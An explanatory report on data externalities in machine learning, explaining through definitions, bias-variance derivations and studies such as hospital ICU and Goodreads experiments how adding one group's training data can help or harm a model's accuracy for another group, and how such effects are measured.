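# Data externalities in machine learning: how training data from one group changes performance for other groups

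## What is a data externality between groups?

In machine learning, a data externality is a change in how well a model works for one group of people caused by training data about other people. A hospital or social media company usually trains one model for everybody it serves, so examples from every group shape the same parameters. Adding examples from one group can therefore raise or lower the model's accuracy for another. Economists use the word "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. The term fits fairly well here, since patients whose predictions get worse had no say over whose records went into the training set.

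Hospitals run into this when they pool records. A single hospital often has too few patients with a given disease, or from a given ethnic group, to train a good model. As Shen, Raji and Chen observe in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), the easiest remedy is to add records from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tried this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, trained it again with 1,000 more from one other hospital, and compared the two models on the first hospital's patients. At hospital 458, the extra records raised overall accuracy no matter which hospital supplied them. Accuracy rose for White and Black patients, but it fell almost every time for patients whose recorded ethnicity was "Other".

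That last result rests on too few patients to give a precise effect size. "Other" covers 132 of the hospital's 2,456 patients, so a test set of 400 would hold only about 20 of them, and a single patient would move the group's accuracy by around five points. Still, the hospital's overall score went up while the model seems to have got worse for a small group of its patients, and that pattern matters for the rest of this report.

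### Basic terms

A training set is the set of examples from which a model learns. Each example pairs features, such as a patient's lab values, with a label, such as whether the patient survived. A source group is a group that supplies training examples, and an evaluation group is one on which the trained model's performance is measured. The two can differ. At hospital 458, the source groups were hospitals and the evaluation groups were ethnic categories, so the added records included some "Other" patients.

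The allocation is the share of the training set that comes from each source group. If a set has 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, the allocation is one half for each hospital.

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest version is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Group risk is the average loss expected on new examples from one evaluation group. With 0-or-1 loss, it is the group's error rate. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over the whole training set. Every example counts equally in that average, so a change that slightly lowers the loss on each of 950 examples can reduce the average even if it raises the loss much more on each of the other 50.

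Researchers also report worst-group accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

### The formal definition

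The standard definition comes from Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*. Suppose there are *k* source groups, and the training set has n₁ examples from group 1, n₂ from group 2, and so on. Fix a training procedure, meaning a class of models (all linear models, for instance) and the loss that training minimizes. Now draw a random training set with those sizes, train a model on it, and find its risk for evaluation group *e*. The average of that risk over all possible draws is the expected group risk, which we can write as

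R̄ₑ(n₁, …, nₖ).

There is a negative data externality on group *e* if some smaller sizes n′₁ ≤ n₁, …, n′ₖ ≤ nₖ exist for which

R̄ₑ(n′₁, …, n′ₖ) < R̄ₑ(n₁, …, nₖ).

A data externality is negative for a group when, on average, the group would get a better model from some smaller random sample of the same sources. It is positive when data from another group lower the first group's risk. Both can hold for one pair of groups, because the first few thousand outside examples may help and the next hundred thousand may hurt.

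A data externality is defined relative to a training procedure, so "group B's data harm group A" is a claim about a particular model trained in a particular way. The same records can produce an externality with a small linear model and none with a model flexible enough to treat the groups differently. Tuning also matters. When Rolf, Packer and colleagues predicted five-star ratings from book reviews, they chose the strength of a penalty on large coefficients separately for each training set. When they classified toxic comments, they kept the learning rate and similar settings fixed and counted those settings as part of the procedure. Retuning the toxicity model for every mix of data would be a different procedure and might well produce different externalities.

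The definition also averages over random draws of the training data, so a single retraining that goes badly because of an unlucky sample does not count as an externality. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, make the same distinction for learning curves, which plot a model's error against the size of its training set. The curve for any single sequence of training sets can rise by chance, but the expected curve can also rise, which surprises people.

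Although the name refers to effects between groups, the inequality as written also covers harm from a group's own data, because the larger training set may differ from the smaller one only in group *e*'s examples. Loog and Viering collect cases of such harm. In "peaking", the error of certain linear classifiers rises as the number of examples approaches the number of input features and then falls. In "dipping", the error rises and never recovers, which requires a model class that excludes the best predictor and a training loss that differs from the measure used for evaluation.

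In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) looked for such behaviour in a large database of learning curves and found significant irregularities in about 14% of them. That figure overstates the harm, because it includes curves on which the error never rises but improvement fails to slow down in the usual way. It also varies widely by method, from about 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression to 46% for quadratic discriminant analysis, an older statistical classifier.

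Isolating effects between groups requires holding the evaluation group's own examples fixed and varying only the other groups' examples. Rolf, Packer and colleagues did this in their experiments, though their formula does not require it.

### Adding data and reallocating it

"More data from group B" can describe two quite different changes. A developer can put B's examples on top of what is already there. Or, with a fixed budget for labelling or computing, the developer can swap some of group A's examples for B's, which is reallocation. Suppose the error rates for group A came out like this (the numbers are invented):

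| Training set | Examples from A | Examples from B | Total | A's share | A's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% | 10% |
| Add 1,000 from B | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 40% | 9% |
| Swap 400 of A's for 400 of B's | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% | 12% |
| Drop 400 of A's, add nothing | 400 | 200 | 600 | 67% | 13% |

Adding and swapping both cut A's share from 80% to 40%, but adding lowers A's error and swapping raises it. In the bottom row, with A held at 400 examples, B's extra 400 lower A's error from 13% to 12%. B's data help A in both comparisons, and the swap hurts A because A loses examples of its own. Someone who saw only the starting point and the swap would probably conclude that B's data harm A.

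A group's share of the training data falls both when data from other groups is added and when that data replaces some of the group's own. The two cases are easy to confuse because a graph of the group's accuracy against its share looks much the same whether or not the total amount of data also changed.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested reallocation in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They took partly trained classifiers and continued training them on sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one collection when the further training included none of them.

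A steep line in an experiment like the skin-lesion one shows only that a group's own examples help it more than other people's do. The other examples may still help, so the result doesn't establish that they did harm. A flat line is even easier to misread. It might mean that outside examples are about as useful as the group's own, which would be a large positive externality, or that the extra training did little to improve performance for any group.

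Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report both kinds of change in *When More is Less*. They trained chest X-ray models on one hospital's images and then on two hospitals' images together, for every pairing of four hospitals and nine diagnostic labels. Worst-group accuracy fell in 43% of the comparisons when they added the second hospital. When they cut the combined set back to the original size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51%. The difference of 8 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the removed examples had helped.

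The four groups in each comparison were the patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. The 43% is therefore not an exact count of harm between groups, because the worst-served group could belong to the hospital that had just supplied the new data.

### Why overall accuracy can hide the effect

Overall performance is an average over groups, and small groups carry little weight in it. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the risk for a whole population as

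R = γ₁R₁ + γ₂R₂ + … + γₖRₖ,

where Rᵢ is the risk of group *i* and γᵢ is that group's share of the population the model serves. (That share can differ from the group's allocation, which is its share of the training set.)

At hospital 458, about 63% of patients are White, 30% Black and 5% "Other". Suppose new data raise accuracy by two points for White and Black patients and lower it by ten points for "Other" patients. Overall accuracy would rise by more than a point. With the same gains for White and Black patients, accuracy for "Other" patients would have to fall by roughly 35 points before overall accuracy stopped improving. A hospital that checks only overall accuracy would therefore adopt the new model despite the loss for "Other" patients.

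A high average accuracy can conceal much lower accuracy on the worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The rarest combination, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training examples. This result is not evidence of an externality, because they added no outside data.

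Worst-group accuracy partly corrects this, but it measures only the group with the lowest accuracy. If that group's accuracy stays the same while the second-worst group's falls but remains above it, the metric does not change.

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) shows that the overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the groups' own AUROCs, because it also compares positives in one group with negatives in another. In the paper's toy example of six people in two groups, the model orders eight of the nine positive-negative pairs correctly, for an overall AUROC of 0.89. Within the second group, it orders one of two pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The overall log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the overall Brier score, the average squared error of the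 predicted probabilities, are weighted averages of the groups' own scores.

Rolf, Packer and colleagues therefore compute AUROC within each group. This solves the mixing problem, but a model that ranks a group's members perfectly can still score all of them too high. The researchers accept this because they assume the user knows each person's group and can set a separate cut-off for it. If everyone faces the same cut-off, within-group AUROC can be high even when the decisions are bad.

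### Other uses of the word

Economists were writing about data externalities before 2022, but they use the term differently. The tutorial *The Sign of Data Externalities* (Cui, Haupt and colleagues, 2021) defines them as some consumers' data revealing information about others. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) measures the externality as a consumer's expected benefit when everyone else shares data and she doesn't, minus her expected benefit when nobody shares. The result can be positive or negative, because other people's data may help her work out what she wants but may also help a seller work out how much she would pay.

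*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) argues that people end up sharing too much, since someone whose information has already leaked through others has less reason to guard it. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) is a recent example of this line of work. In this research, consumers are harmed because a firm predicts them too well, whereas the patients at hospital 458 are harmed by a model's poor predictions.

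*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to the machine-learning sense. The researchers study algorithms that learn while serving people, such as a navigation app that tries out routes, and examine how a majority's presence changes a minority's rewards. They measure this effect using minority regret, the total reward the minority misses compared with the best possible choices. In one example with *T* users, a standard algorithm's minority regret grows at least in proportion to √T when the algorithm serves everyone, but stays constant when it serves only the minority. A slight change to the example reverses the result, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two cases.

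In their model, however, the harm comes from exploration, not from groups needing different policies, since a single policy is best for everyone. The algorithm's own choices determine which data it collects, which cannot happen with a fixed training set.

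## Why can data from one group lower accuracy for another?

Adding another group's data changes two parts of a model's error at once, and the two often move in opposite directions. Statisticians call them variance and bias. Variance is the error that comes from the luck of the draw. A hospital that trains the same kind of model on two random samples of its patients gets two somewhat different models, and with small samples they can differ a lot. Bias, in this sense, has nothing to do with prejudice. It is the error that would remain after averaging over every sample the hospital might have drawn, because training settles on the wrong answer even on average. For squared error, the two parts add up exactly:

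expected squared error = bias² + variance.

(If the outcome itself is noisy, there is also a third part, which no model can remove.)

More training examples usually lower the variance of a model's predictions. If the new examples come from people who differ from group A, they also tend to raise the bias for group A. Whether predictions for group A get better or worse depends on which change has the larger effect on error.

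### Two groups and one average

The trade-off is easy to compute when the model is a single number. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the average of some lab value in group A. It has n_A measurements from group A and n_B from group B, and it uses the average of all n = n_A + n_B measurements as its estimate. Within each group, measurements vary around the group's true average with variance s², and the two groups' true averages differ by D.

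The pooled average misses A's true value by B's share of the data times the gap, or (n_B/n)D. That is the bias. The variance is s²/n, because averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n. The expected squared error for A is therefore

(n_B/n)²D² + s²/n.

With A's data alone, the error is s²/n_A. Pooling does better if

(n_B/n)²D² < s²/n_A − s²/n.

The right-hand side equals s²n_B/(n_A·n), so dividing both sides by (n_B/n)² leaves

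D² < s²(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

Now take s = 1 and D = 0.2, so that the groups' averages differ by a fifth of the typical spread between individuals.

| Measurements from B | A's error with 10 of its own | A's error with 100 of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 |
| 14 | 0.0553 | 0.0094 |
| 100 | 0.0421 | 0.0150 |
| 1,000 | 0.0402 | 0.0340 |

With 100 measurements from A, adding 14 from B lowers the error the most, but only by 6%. If the clinic adds 34 or more, its error is higher than if it ignored B, and 1,000 measurements from B more than triple the error. With 10 measurements from A, any amount of B's data lowers the error, and 1,000 measurements cut it by 60%.

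Both columns have the same data from B and the same gap between the groups, and differ only in how accurate A's estimate would be without B's data. As the amount of data from B grows, A's error approaches D², or 0.04, which is the error from using B's average for A. A's own data alone give a lower error than that once n_A exceeds s²/D², which is 25 here. B's data can therefore harm A, compared with having no data from B, only when A has enough data of its own.

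When A has between 13 and 25 measurements, any amount of B's data is better than none, but beyond some point adding more raises A's error. With 20 measurements from A, the error is 0.050 with no data from B, 0.034 with 33 measurements from B, and 0.039 with 1,000. This still counts as a negative data externality under the formal definition, because a smaller sample from B would give A a lower error. A developer who only compared training with and without B's data would miss this effect.

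Rolf and colleagues saw something similar when they predicted ratings from book reviews. Adding reviews from another genre tended to make predictions worse only once the training set held enough reviews from the genre being evaluated. They hypothesize that the training data eventually "saturate" the model, so that the remaining reduction in variance no longer outweighs the added bias. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026) builds the same trade-off into simulations of ten shops. Pooling the shops' records reduces noise when the shops are alike but biases each shop's estimates when they differ. Pooling also helps less as each shop's own record grows from 30 to 500 examples.

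Nearly the same rule holds for linear regression. *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact error of a linear model that two groups share up to a scale factor. It measures the gap between the groups as the expected squared distance between their true coefficients. Any amount of outside data helps if that gap is no larger than the error of a model trained on the group's own data. In the paper's simulation, with 100 features and 300 examples from the group under evaluation, that limit is 0.125. When the gap is between 0.125 and 0.375, outside data help only up to a certain amount, and above 0.375 they never help. The simulated errors matched these predictions.

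Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, reach a formula that looks even more like the clinic's. Take their large-sample result, drop the penalty on large coefficients and give both groups the same noise variance σ². Pooling then helps if

(gap between the groups' coefficients)² < dσ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where d is the number of features. This is the clinic's condition with dσ² in place of s². A model with more coefficients to estimate has more variance to lose, so it can tolerate a larger difference between the groups.

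With several source groups, a single figure for the gap can be misleading. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) points out that a few very different sources can make the overall gap look large, so a method that borrows from all the sources together may borrow too little from the similar ones.

### A model too simple for both groups

In the clinic, the bias arises because one number cannot equal two different averages. Larger models have the same problem when they cannot represent both groups' patterns at once.

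Rolf and colleagues show how data from one group can lower accuracy for another with a simulation in which each person has one feature, *x*, and one outcome, *y*. In group A, y = −x − 10 plus a little noise, and *x* is centred on 10. In group B, y = −x + 10 plus the same noise, and *x* is centred on −10. The slopes are equal but the intercepts differ, and the model has to fit one line to both groups. A's error rises steadily as examples from B are added.

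Pooling the data distorts the slope as well as the intercept. A's points lie low and to the right, while B's lie high and to the left, so a single line through both clouds has to be steeper than either group's true line. If the stated spread of 5 for *x* is a standard deviation, the best shared line for equal numbers from each group has a slope of −1.8 instead of −1. A's expected squared error is then about 21, compared with about 1 for a line fitted to A alone. B's data could in principle have improved the slope estimate, since the true slope is the same in both groups, but they make it worse because the shared line has no separate intercept for each group.

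In this case, giving each group its own intercept removes the harm for any number of examples, but making the model larger in some other way might not. The problem is worst when two groups give opposite labels to the same example, because no model can predict both labels correctly unless its input identifies the group.

### Noisier data from one group

Data from one group can raise another group's error even when both groups follow the same true pattern. In a second simulation, Rolf and colleagues gave both groups the line y = −x − 10, but made B's outcomes much noisier and its values of *x* less spread out. Adding a small or moderate number of examples from B raised A's error, but adding a very large number lowered it, with a clear benefit by about 100,000 examples.

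The clinic can show why. Set the gap D to zero and let the noise variance be s_A² for group A and s_B² for group B. There is no bias now, and the pooled average has variance

(n_A·s_A² + n_B·s_B²)/n².

This is lower than s_A²/n_A only if n_B/n_A > s_B²/s_A² − 2. So B's data never increase the error if their noise variance is less than twice A's. If it is nine times A's, B has to supply more than seven times as many measurements as A before pooling reduces the error. In that case, with 100 measurements from A and s_A² = 1, the error is 0.0100 with no data from B, 0.0250 with 100 measurements from B, 0.0100 again with 700 and 0.0075 with 1,000.

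The harm arises because a plain average gives noisy and precise measurements equal weight. If the clinic instead weights each measurement by the inverse of its noise variance, 100 measurements from B lower the error to 0.0090. Rolf and colleagues recommend similar reweighting for their second simulation. Training separate models would also prevent the harm, but it would lose the benefit that B's measurements provide when there are many of them.

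Cherkaoui and colleagues find the same contrast in their formula. The harm from noise in the source data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n_B, while the harm from a gap between the groups' coefficients does not shrink. In principle, a developer could learn something about the cause by adding more of B's data and tracking A's error. If the error keeps rising, the groups probably follow different patterns, but if it peaks and then falls, noise is the more likely cause. In Rolf and colleagues' simulation, though, one would need a very large sample to see the error fall.

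### Different base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label. Base rates often differ between groups even when the signs of a positive case are the same. In the online comments that Rolf and colleagues used, annotators judged 24% of comments about Muslims toxic, compared with 11% of those about Christians.

Suppose some phrase is three times as common in toxic comments as in other comments, whichever group they concern. By Bayes' rule, a comment with that phrase has a 49% chance of being toxic if it is about Muslims and a 27% chance if it is about Christians. A model that cannot tell which group a comment concerns has to give the same estimate for both. The more comments about Christians the training set contains, the closer that estimate gets to 27%. If the cut-off for classifying a comment as toxic were 40%, the model would start to miss toxic comments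 about Muslims once its estimate fell below that level.

A uniform shift like this would not change within-group AUROC. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues trained models on skin-lesion images from several medical studies, then left out one study at a time. Leaving out studies with few malignant lesions sometimes improved performance on studies with many. The researchers suggest that differences in base rates explain part of this. But they mostly measured AUROC, so a uniform shift in the scores can't fully explain the improvement. Something in the images must have changed how the model ranked the lesions.

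### A feature that gives away the source

One likely cause is a feature that reveals which study an image came from. Of the 16,965 training images in that experiment, 7,401 came from a study called SONIC. All of the lesions in that study were benign, and many of its photographs contain brightly coloured dots, so a model can learn a spurious correlation between dots and benign lesions. Training with the SONIC images gave an AUROC of 0.890 on images from the other studies, compared with 0.905 without them.

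It is less obvious how the dots could hurt performance on images without them. The model may also have learned to treat subtler traits of the SONIC photographs, such as their lighting, as signs of a benign lesion, and images from other studies may share those traits. Or it may have learned little from the SONIC images about what benign lesions look like, because the dots were enough to classify those images. Rolf and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the drop might have some other cause.

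A marker of where data came from can do harm when base rates differ between sources and the marker, or something like it, also appears in the evaluation group. Models seem most prone to such shortcuts when the marker is easier to spot than what they are supposed to predict. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers under controlled conditions and found that the models exaggerated the links between group and label in the training data mainly when group membership was easier to recognize than the class. Medical scans are an obvious concern, and at least one pneumonia classifier worked only on X-rays from certain hospitals.

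### Features on different scales

B's data can raise A's error even when the two groups share a pattern and the labels have no noise. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, consider two groups whose features differ only in scale, as when two hospitals record the same measurements in different units. Their model passes the features through a fixed random layer and trains only the layer after it. A's error spikes when the width of the random layer is close to the total number of examples. If A's features have the larger scale, A's error also spikes when the width is close to the number of A's examples.

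When a model is trained on A alone, its error spikes only where its width matches A's sample size, so adding B's data creates a new spike at a larger width. The formula gives A's error with and without B's data, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. With 2,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance within each group, 500 examples from each group, and B's features on a far smaller scale, B's data raise A's error from 2.25 to 3.75 at a width of 750 but lower it from 0.86 to 0.67 at a width of 4,000.

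This mechanism is probably easier to avoid than the others. Converting all the data to the same units would remove a pure difference in scale. The spikes appear in models with almost no penalty on large coefficients, and a larger penalty usually flattens them. But Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also find the spikes when the groups' features vary in different directions to different degrees, and a change of units would not fix that.

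### How another group's data can help

Every mechanism so far has a mirror image in which the same data do good. The clearest comes from *Representation Matters*. Rolf and colleagues again assume that two groups share their slopes and differ in their intercepts, as in the simulation with the single line. This time the model has one intercept for each group. For a member of group A, the expected squared error is

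σ²(1 + 1/n_A + O(d/n)),

where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of features and O(d/n) stands for terms that shrink roughly in proportion to d/n.

The 1 comes from noise in the outcome, which no model can predict. The 1/n_A comes from estimating A's intercept, which only A's examples can help with. The last part comes from estimating the slopes, which examples from every group help with. In their derivation, the main term of this last part is d/(n − d − 1).

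Suppose there are 50 features and 100 examples from A. With no data from B, the avoidable part of A's error is about 0.01 + 50/49, or 1.03, times the noise variance. Adding 900 examples from B reduces that multiple to 0.01 + 50/949, or about 0.06, even though B has a different intercept. More data from B could bring it closer to 0.01 but not below, because B's data can't help estimate A's intercept.

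Data from a group with a different intercept can make a model with one intercept much less accurate and a model with two intercepts much more accurate. The extra flexibility has a drawback, because the group-specific parts of a model are learned only from that group's examples. In further experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that models could be less accurate for groups with few training examples when the features included group membership.

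Data from people unlike group A can help A more than data from people like them. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two groups have the same coefficients but different feature distributions. The source group's data help A more than the same number of examples with A's own feature distribution would if the source group supplies fewer examples than A, and less if it supplies more.

The roles of bias and variance can also switch when a group has fewer examples than there are features. A model trained on those examples alone has a large bias, because they leave many combinations of features untested. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) studies a method for this case that carries over what a model learned from a source group. The transfer always raises the variance, and it improves accuracy if it lowers the bias by more. With uncorrelated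 features, it does harm whenever the difference between the two groups' coefficients is at least as large as the coefficients themselves. This limit allows a much larger difference between groups than the clinic's does, which makes sense when the group's own data provide so little information.

Researchers sometimes measure the effect of pooling by the gap between the groups' errors. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap under one pooled model with the gap under separate models, and finds that pooling can widen it even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlation. A wider gap may be unfair, but it does not show that one group's data harmed the other. If the errors fall from 0.10 and 0.12 under separate models to 0.05 and 0.09 under a pooled model, the gap doubles even though both groups are better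 off.

### A general bound for mixed data

All of these calculations assume a particular kind of data, and most of them assume a linear model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee for classifiers that needs far weaker assumptions. Let *m* be the size of the training set and β the share that comes from A. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two groups' average losses, with weight α on A's and 1 − α on B's. (Ordinary pooled training sets α = β.) Write R_A for A's error rate, ĥ for the model that training picks and h* for the best model for A in the class. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

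R_A(ĥ) ≤ R_A(h*) + 4K√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)G.

K is analogous to variance. It equals √([2d·log(2(m + 1)) + 2·log(8/δ)]/m), where *d* is now the VC dimension, a standard measure of model capacity. Ignoring constants and logarithms, K is about √(d/m), so it shrinks as the training set grows.

G measures how far apart the groups are, and it has two main ingredients. One compares how often two models disagree on A's examples with how often they disagree on B's, and takes the largest difference that any pair of models in the class can produce. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it. The other is the sum of the error rates on A and B for the single model that does best on both together. (G also includes an allowance for estimating the first ingredient from a sample.)

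Under ordinary pooled training, the square root equals 1 and the last term becomes 2(1 − β)G, which is twice B's share of the data times the distance between the groups. The bias in the clinic was also B's share times the gap. If α = 1, B's data get no weight and the middle term becomes 4K/√β, which depends almost entirely on how many examples A has.

The bound helps in choosing how much weight to give B's data. Once A has more than about d/G² examples, the guarantee is best when B's data get no weight, much as the clinic's threshold was s²/D². With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a distance of 0.715, chosen to resemble the researchers' experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. Past that point, no amount of B's data would improve the guarantee. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of clothing, adding reviews of other products to the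 training data. Each time, the weight that minimized an approximate version of the bound gave a low test error.

But the bound cannot settle whether B's data help or hurt, because it only sets an upper limit on A's error. That limit can rise when B's data are added even if the actual error falls. In the clinic example, there are 100 measurements from A, well past the threshold of 25, so a rule like the bound's would discard B's data. Yet adding 14 measurements from B still lowers the error. Yang and colleagues make the general point that establishing harm also requires a lower limit on the error, which guarantees of this type do not provide.

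The ceiling can also be too high to be useful. The estimated distance between clothing reviews and reviews of books or DVDs was by itself well above one half, which is the error rate expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Estimating the error of the best shared model also requires labelled examples from A, and Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of those would hardly need B's data.

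The exact formulas show whether one group's data help or harm another group, but mostly for linear models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists extending them to modern neural networks as an open problem. Subramonian and colleagues warn that some of the mechanisms may work differently in nonlinear networks. For most models in use today, finding out whether one group's data harm another means training the model with and without those data.

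## How is the effect measured?

Researchers measure a data externality by training the same kind of model on different mixes of data and testing each version on the same people. What they can learn depends on which mixes they compare and on less obvious choices about metrics, tuning and training time.

### Ways to vary the training data

The most direct design keeps group A's training examples fixed and adds group B's in steps, so any change in the model's performance on A comes from B's data or from chance. With enough steps, the results also show where adding B's data stops helping A and starts hurting it. This design doesn't show whether B's examples help A more or less than extra examples from A would. To find that out, Tan and colleagues trained a control model for each hospital, adding 1,000 more of its own patients instead of 1,000 from elsewhere.

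A design that needs fewer training runs starts with a model trained on all the sources, then retrains it with each source left out in turn. Rolf and colleagues did this with the skin-lesion studies in *Representation Matters*. With *k* sources it takes only *k* + 1 training runs, but it produces a single number per source, so it can't show a turning point like the one in the clinic example. It can also underestimate the effect of sources that overlap. If two hospitals have similar patients, removing either one may change little, even though removing both would reduce performance substantially.

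Reallocation keeps the total number of training examples fixed and varies each group's share. It suits a developer with a fixed budget. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues set the total to the size of the smallest group, so they had enough examples to vary each group's share from 0% to 100%. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) compares models trained at several ratios of men to women. To separate the effect of adding B's data from the effect of losing A's, researchers can use a grid of training runs that varies the number of examples from each group. Along a row, the number from A stays fixed while the number from B grows, and along a diagonal the total stays fixed.

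When there are many data sources, researchers often test every pair and arrange the results in a matrix. Tan and colleagues used 12 hospitals, which made 144 pairings for each type of model, including the controls. Researchers have built similar matrices for languages. A matrix can show that data from hospital 1 helps hospital 2 but not the reverse. It doesn't show how three or more sources combine, and testing every combination of 12 hospitals would take 4,095 training runs.

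### The Goodreads experiment

Rolf and colleagues' book-review experiment is a good example of adding data in steps. They took 500,000 reviews from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Half the reviews were of history and biography books, and half were of fantasy and paranormal fiction. The training set had 400,000 reviews, split equally between the genres, which left 100,000 for validation and testing. The task was to predict from a review's text whether the reviewer gave five stars, which about 40% of reviewers did in each genre.

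The researchers scored each review on 1,000 words. Each score reflects how often the word appears in the review and how rare it is in other reviews. The model was a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. It trains quickly, which matters because every mix of data needs its own models. For each curve, the researchers fixed the number of reviews from the genre under evaluation and added reviews from the other genre. Each point is the average AUROC on the genre under evaluation across ten random training sets.

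Harm appeared mainly on the curves with many reviews from the genre under evaluation. Some curves rose and then fell, so the best model for a genre sometimes used a moderate number of reviews from the other one. The drops were small. To measure their size, Rolf and colleagues define the largest externality on group *e* as

Δₑ = max [R̄ₑ(n₁, …, nₖ) − R̄ₑ(n′₁, …, n′ₖ)],

where the maximum is over all smaller training sets. On a graph of AUROC, the equivalent is the drop from the curve's peak to its right-hand end. Δₑ is also a minimum for how much the group could gain at no cost to anyone else. The developer could train a second model on the best smaller set, use it only for group *e*, and keep the original model for everybody outside the group.

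Two details of the set-up affect how to read the curves. First, the word features came from all 500,000 reviews, so even a model trained only on history reviews used a vocabulary drawn partly from fantasy. The experiment therefore does not measure any effect a second genre has by changing the vocabulary. Second, the random training sets overlap more as they grow. If the researchers sampled without replacement, all ten draws at the right-hand end were the same 400,000 reviews, so a narrow error band there is little guide to the results from a fresh sample.

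### Choices that change the answer

A uniform shift in a group's scores can change its accuracy but not its AUROC, as in the earlier example of toxic comments. An experiment that reports only AUROC can therefore miss this kind of harm completely. Tan and colleagues show that a group's error rate is at least the gap between the share of its members that the model labels positive and the true share. If 30% of a group are positive and the model labels 20% positive, at least 10% of its predictions for that group are wrong.

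Tuning can favour one group or one method. In the Goodreads experiment, the lasso penalty came from cross-validation on each training set. If the validation reviews came from the same mix, as is usual, a training set of mostly fantasy reviews would get a penalty suited to fantasy, even when the model was tested on history reviews. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues used the same setting for ordinary training at every allocation but let the settings for reweighting and group DRO vary. Some of the advantage of those two methods might therefore come from the extra tuning.

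The effect of training time is easy to overlook. Rolf and colleagues trained their toxic-comment models for 50,000 steps of 64 comments each, or 3.2 million comments counting repeats, whatever the size of the training set. A model trained only on the 21,006 comments about Muslims would have trained on each one about 152 times, while a model trained on all 405,130 comments would have trained on each one about eight times. Adding other groups' comments therefore also cut the number of times the model trained on each comment about Muslims by about 95%.

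Fixing the number of passes over the data would keep that exposure constant, but the larger training set would then get about 19 times as many steps. Either choice influences the result. A developer with a fixed computing budget will care more about the comparison that fixes the number of steps, while neither comparison may apply to one who trains until the loss stops falling.

The measured effect also depends on how the groups are defined. In Rolf and colleagues' framework, each training example has one source group, but evaluation groups can overlap. A comment about Muslim women counts towards the results for both Muslims and women, so those two results are not independent. Coarse groups can hide effects that cancel out. When the researchers divided some of the skin-lesion studies into sub-studies, they found images from one part of a study affected results on another. Finer groups would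 reveal more of these effects, but they leave fewer people in each group to test on.

### How much of a change is noise?

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on who happens to be in the test set. If its true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *m* independent cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/m).

If a model's true accuracy for a group is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2 percentage points with 400 test cases and 6.3 points with 40. A measured value usually lies within two standard errors of the true value, so with 40 test cases the measured accuracy could be anywhere from about 67% to 93%.

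An externality is a difference in performance between two models, so its sampling error depends on both. If researchers test the models on separate sets of people, the variances of the two estimates add. If they test both on the same people, they can make a paired comparison, which counts only the cases where exactly one model is right. When the models have about the same accuracy and such cases make up a share *q* of the *m* test cases, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/m). The table assumes 80% accuracy and *q* = 8%.

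| Test cases in the group | Error of one accuracy | Error of a difference, separate test sets | Error of a difference, same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| 40 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.045 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 3,200 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Even with a paired comparison, a group of 40 people has to gain or lose about nine points before the change can be distinguished from chance. Detecting a one-point change takes about 3,200 people from that group.

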